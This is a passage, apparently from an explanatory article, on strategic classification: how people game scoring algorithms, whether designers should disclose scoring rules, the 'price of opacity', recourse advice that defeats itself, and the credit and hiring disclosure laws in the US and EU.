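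A score can remain informative even when people change their behaviour a lot. If all drivers become more careful by the same amount, an insurer can still tell which ones are safer. But employers learn less from cover letters when only some applicants use an AI tool.

People should also respond more when more is at stake, and in Kenya the change in behaviour was roughly proportional to the reward. But participants could earn at most about $10 a week, far less than a borrower might save on a mortgage with a slightly higher credit score. People with that much to gain would probably try harder and for longer, and might pay someone to find out how the score works.

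## Should people be told how they are scored?

If designers published their scoring rules, nobody would need to pay to find out how a score works. Many refuse because they expect people to game a published rule. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, uses a scoring algorithm to choose which tax returns to audit, and keeps both the algorithm and the scores secret. Judges have accepted that releasing people's scores could help them avoid an audit. When the campaign group Consumers Union tried to obtain the scoring models of several insurers, including AIG and State Farm, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that secrecy was in the public interest.

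### When disclosure does harm

Cofone and Strandburg, who collected these examples, think that designers exaggerate the danger of disclosure. Disclosure does harm only if it tells people something new about a feature that is loosely tied to the quality being scored, they can change that feature, a more favourable decision is worth the effort to them, and the change leads to worse decisions.

An employer hiring people to restock shelves might use an algorithm that favours tall applicants. Short applicants who learn this can't change their height, but they can point out that they are better at stocking lower shelves. Police might look for drug couriers among passengers who pay cash for a plane ticket at the last minute. Couriers who learned this could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but that would leave a record and might not suit their business.

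People sometimes improve an algorithm's decision by giving it misleading information. For example, an algorithm trained on past hiring decisions may have learned to mark down applicants with certain names. An applicant who uses a different name corrects that error.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that designers can usually publish much without risk. People can't change which outcome the designer chose to predict, so the parole board in their earlier example could safely reveal that it predicts rearrest. Prisoners and the public could then argue about whether rearrest is a fair stand-in for violent crime. Designers can often list the features too, as long as they keep the weights secret. Canadian banks publish the measures they use to assess mortgage risk, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming of them.

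This argument holds only while the features stay hard to change, as cover letters on Freelancer.com did not.

### What designers may be hiding

Designers can benefit from secrecy because it saves them from having to defend a poor rule. Suppose a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. The company is right to fear gaming, since anyone can buy a subscription, but a subscription is also a weak proxy feature. If the company had to publish the rule, it might switch to grades in software engineering courses, which are harder to fake. Applicants who studied to raise their grades would become better engineers.

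Cofone and Strandburg argue that a designer who cites the danger of gaming should be able to explain which feature people would change and why the result would be worse. They don't measure how often designers use gaming as an excuse.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming in much the same way but see far more of it. They describe four tactics:

- People avoid being scored, as drivers do when they take back roads around a police checkpoint.
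- They change their conduct, for example by buying carrots they never eat to impress a health insurer.
- They falsify the data, for example by understating their income on a tax return.
- They flood the system with misleading data. More than a million Facebook users "checked in" at the Standing Rock pipeline protest when police were rumoured to be using the site to identify protesters.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that changed conduct is the only serious threat in most settings. They expect little falsification, and they argue that people can rarely get something they want without being scored for it.

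Bambauer and Zarsky treat secrecy as only one of a designer's possible responses to gaming. The designer can also collect more data, change the model often or rely on features that are harder to change. When people put fitness trackers on their dogs, the makers improved the sensors, which made step counts more accurate for everyone. A rule based on features that nobody can change would be very hard to game, but it would leave rejected people with no way to improve their chances.

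Bambauer and Zarsky list four values at stake (autonomy, accuracy, fair distribution and efficiency) and deliberately don't rank them. Gaming a score usually makes it less accurate, but it also gives people some control over how others judge them. Wealthier and better-educated people are generally better placed to game scores, although poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. Bambauer and Zarsky suspect that people are more likely to call gaming cheating when poorer people do it.

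### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a designer's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f,\hat{f}) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

The first term is the share of wrong decisions when the designer uses the rule $f$ and people respond to their guess $\hat{f}$. The second is the share when people know $f$. If the first share is larger, the designer would do better to publish the rule.

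The college in the earlier example has a cut-off of 0.8. Its applicants are qualified if they start at 0.6 or above, and each can raise their score by up to 0.2. When the college publishes the cut-off, it makes no mistakes. But if it keeps the cut-off secret and everyone believes it is 0.75, applicants who start between 0.55 and 0.75 raise their scores only to 0.75, and those who start between 0.75 and 0.8 stay where they are. The college then rejects every qualified applicant who started between 0.6 and 0.8, or 20 percent of all applicants. This increase in the error rate, called the price of opacity, is 20 percentage points, even though the applicants' guess was off by only 0.05.

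Guessing slightly too low can have a large effect because people who raise their scores stop exactly where they think the cut-off is. Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone believed the cut-off was 0.85, the college would wrongly reject only those who started between 0.6 and 0.65, who would think the cut-off was out of reach. Others would waste effort raising their scores more than they needed to.

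The paper proves that hiding the rule raises the error rate whenever the share of people who would get a different decision if they knew the rule is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. It also tests the effect of hiding the rule on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform, using simulated borrowers who worked out the rule from examples of other people's results. The error rate rose by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples, and by about 4 even when each saw 4,096.

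These results apply to a designer who hides a rule but sets it as strictly as if everyone knew it. The college could use a secret cut-off of 0.6 instead. If nobody responded, it would make no mistakes and qualified applicants would pay nothing, whereas publishing that cut-off would let in unqualified people. The paper accepts that hiding a rule can make it more accurate, and shows that a designer who could predict people's guesses about the rule could allow for them. In the Kenyan experiment, where real people responded, both types of rule were less accurate when disclosed. The theory is therefore a warning against relying on secrecy without knowing what people believe, but it doesn't show that publishing is always more accurate.

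People may also guess the current rule from old ones. Universities often publish past cut-off scores, for example, and applicants may expect this year's to be similar. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies designers who keep updating a rule while people respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the current rule can make the upper bound on the designer's mistakes ten times as high when one measure of how long people remember old rules is set at 0.9. This bound covers the worst case, so a real university might do much better.

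### Who finds out anyway

When a scoring rule is secret, some people can usually learn more about it than others. In the Prosper simulation, some borrowers learned about the rule only from people close to them in the platform's real social network. One well-connected borrower correctly worked out that she would get a loan and changed nothing. Another would also have been approved without changing anything, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she concluded that she had to change her record and was rejected as a result. When borrowers saw only a few examples, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified people it would have accepted had they known the rule.

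The college's secret cut-off would have a similar effect. Suppose half of its applicants have a school counsellor who knows that the cut-off is 0.8, and the other half believe it is 0.75. Both groups can raise their scores equally easily, but among qualified applicants who start between 0.6 and 0.8, everyone with the counsellor's advice gets in and no one else does.

People who game scoring rules for a living may know the most about them. Bambauer and Zarsky note that drug rings know where police have stopped their drivers, while innocent travellers have no such record. Secrecy can therefore keep a rule from honest people, while those with the most to gain from gaming it learn it by trial and error or pay an adviser who has done so. Publishing the rule removes this advantage, but people with more money can still do more with the information.

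### Telling people part of the rule

A designer can also reveal part of a rule. A technology firm might tell job candidates that its interview will cover lists and binary trees without giving them the questions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies designers who may withhold information but may not lie, and people who already have beliefs about the rule.

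In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Being accepted is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 1 point. If the designer publishes a cut-off of 2, everyone who starts above 1 raises their score to 2 and is accepted. Those who started between 1 and 1.9 are unqualified, so 45 percent of decisions are wrong, and no other published cut-off gives a lower error rate.

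Now suppose the designer says only that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and people think there is a 90 percent chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 raises their perceived chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points, so people will move at most 0.1 to reach 2. Only the qualified people, who start above 1.9, are close enough. The real cut-off is 2, so every decision is correct.

The method that achieves this accuracy harms other people. Everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8 climbs to 1.8 and is certain to fail. They make up 45 percent of the population and spend 0.45 each on average. The designer has not lied, but the method works only because unqualified people hold a belief that is mostly wrong. It would probably stop working once they noticed that nobody with a score of 1.8 ever got in.

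*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious people, who change their features only if doing so guarantees success under every rule the designer says it might use. For example, a firm could announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithmic fundamentals. Candidates who are strong in both don't need to do anything, while those who know only one may find the other too much work to learn.

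In a simulation designed to show the benefit, a fully disclosed rule made 88.4 percent of decisions correctly. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5 percent, and announcing three to 99.2 percent. In another simulation, the burden on qualified people first fell as the designer added possible rules, then rose moderately. For any given rule, more vagueness can only increase this burden, but a designer who is allowed to be vague may choose a less demanding rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest a regulator could limit how vague the designer may be. All of this depends on people being as cautious as the model assumes.

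Even full disclosure may mainly benefit the designer. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which firms often gain from disclosing an algorithm but users don't necessarily. For example, the college's published cut-off of 0.8 is perfectly accurate but leaves qualified applicants worse off.

### Advice that stops working

People rejected by a system usually want to know what to do next. Computer scientists call advice on this *recourse*. The most common kind, a counterfactual explanation, describes the smallest or easiest change to a person's features that would have reversed the decision.

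*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows how such advice can defeat itself. In its example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. Good engineers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get a master's degree or post code more often, but applicants can use free tools to post meaningless updates every day.

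Suppose the company interviews people whose features suggest at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. Of 100 applicants who are active on GitHub, 80 are qualified. The company then advises 100 rejected applicants, of whom 10 are qualified, to become more active, and all of them use a tool to do so. Now 90 of the 200 active applicants are qualified, or 45 percent. When the company updates its model, it rejects all 200, including the 80 qualified applicants who were already active.

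If the 100 rejected applicants had instead taken a degree that left 80 of them qualified, and 80 percent of other graduates were also qualified, the company would have had no reason to change its model.

König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if a company that knows an applicant's new features would learn nothing more about their qualifications from knowing that they had followed advice. Advice about a GitHub page doesn't meet this condition, because activity on the page is a weaker sign of skill when it results from advice.

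Advice to change a real cause of the target quality can also fail. In another of their examples, applicants need a certain level of independence to be good engineers, and a degree lowers that level. The company can't observe independence directly, but for applicants without degrees, it can infer it from their GitHub activity. It rejects the least independent of them and tells them to get a degree.

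Suppose the company updates its model on 800 original applicants and 200 people who took this advice. Among the original applicants, 400 have degrees and 220 of those are qualified. Of the 200 who took the advice, none was qualified before and about 36 are now. Only 43 percent of the 600 graduates are then qualified, so the company starts to reject graduates, including those who became better engineers by taking the advice.

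Advice avoids both problems if neither the model nor the advice uses features that are merely effects of the target quality. But dropping those features may make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues show that the company can keep them in the model under some conditions, if it advises people to change only causes. One such condition is that hidden influences on a person, such as the effect of the weather on a patient's mood, are independent from one scoring to the next.

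König and colleagues also tested the methods on data about first-year college grades. After an update, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent among people who had followed the usual kinds of advice, but didn't change among people given advice aimed at real improvement. The researchers simulated the responses and made effects easier to change than causes, so the test shows how badly ordinary advice can fail but not how often it does. To give better advice, the designer also has to know what causes the target quality, which Miller and colleagues showed can't generally be learned from correlations alone.

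### What the law lets people learn

The law sometimes requires disclosure and sometimes protects secrecy. American police generally have to document their grounds for a search, while the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if releasing them could help people evade the law. The table lists people's main rights when a system scores them for credit or jobs.

| Law | Starting date | What a person can learn |
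|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 1970s | The main reasons why a lender refused credit |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, as amended | July 2011 | The credit score behind a refusal and the key factors that lowered it |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | Meaningful information about the logic of significant, fully automated decisions |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 in the Act as adopted | The role of a high-risk system in a decision, and the decision's main elements |
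| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | That an employer will use an automated tool, and which characteristics it assesses |

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons for turning down an applicant, and a low score isn't enough of a reason. But the regulation's official commentary says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Applicants therefore learn which factors hurt them, but not how large a change they need. Someone whose balances are too high can start to pay them down, but someone with a short credit history can do little except wait.

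The EU's data protection law can give people a more useful explanation. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract on credit grounds, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It would help the customer understand or challenge the decision, but König and colleagues show why it may be poor advice about what to do next.

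The AI Act's right to an explanation covers some partly automated decisions, including many about jobs, education and credit. The explanation must give the decision's "main elements", but it need not include the weights or the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The European Commission has proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for the high-risk systems used in these decisions until as late as December 2027.

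New York's law requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, which is enough time to rewrite a résumé but not to gain a qualification. Employers must also publish a summary of a yearly audit that compares the tool's results by sex and race. The law doesn't entitle rejected candidates to an explanation of their own result.

None of these laws requires a designer to accept people who later make the changes an explanation pointed to. Iowa's applicants are in a stronger position because they can calculate exactly what they need, but the Board can still raise the minimum score.
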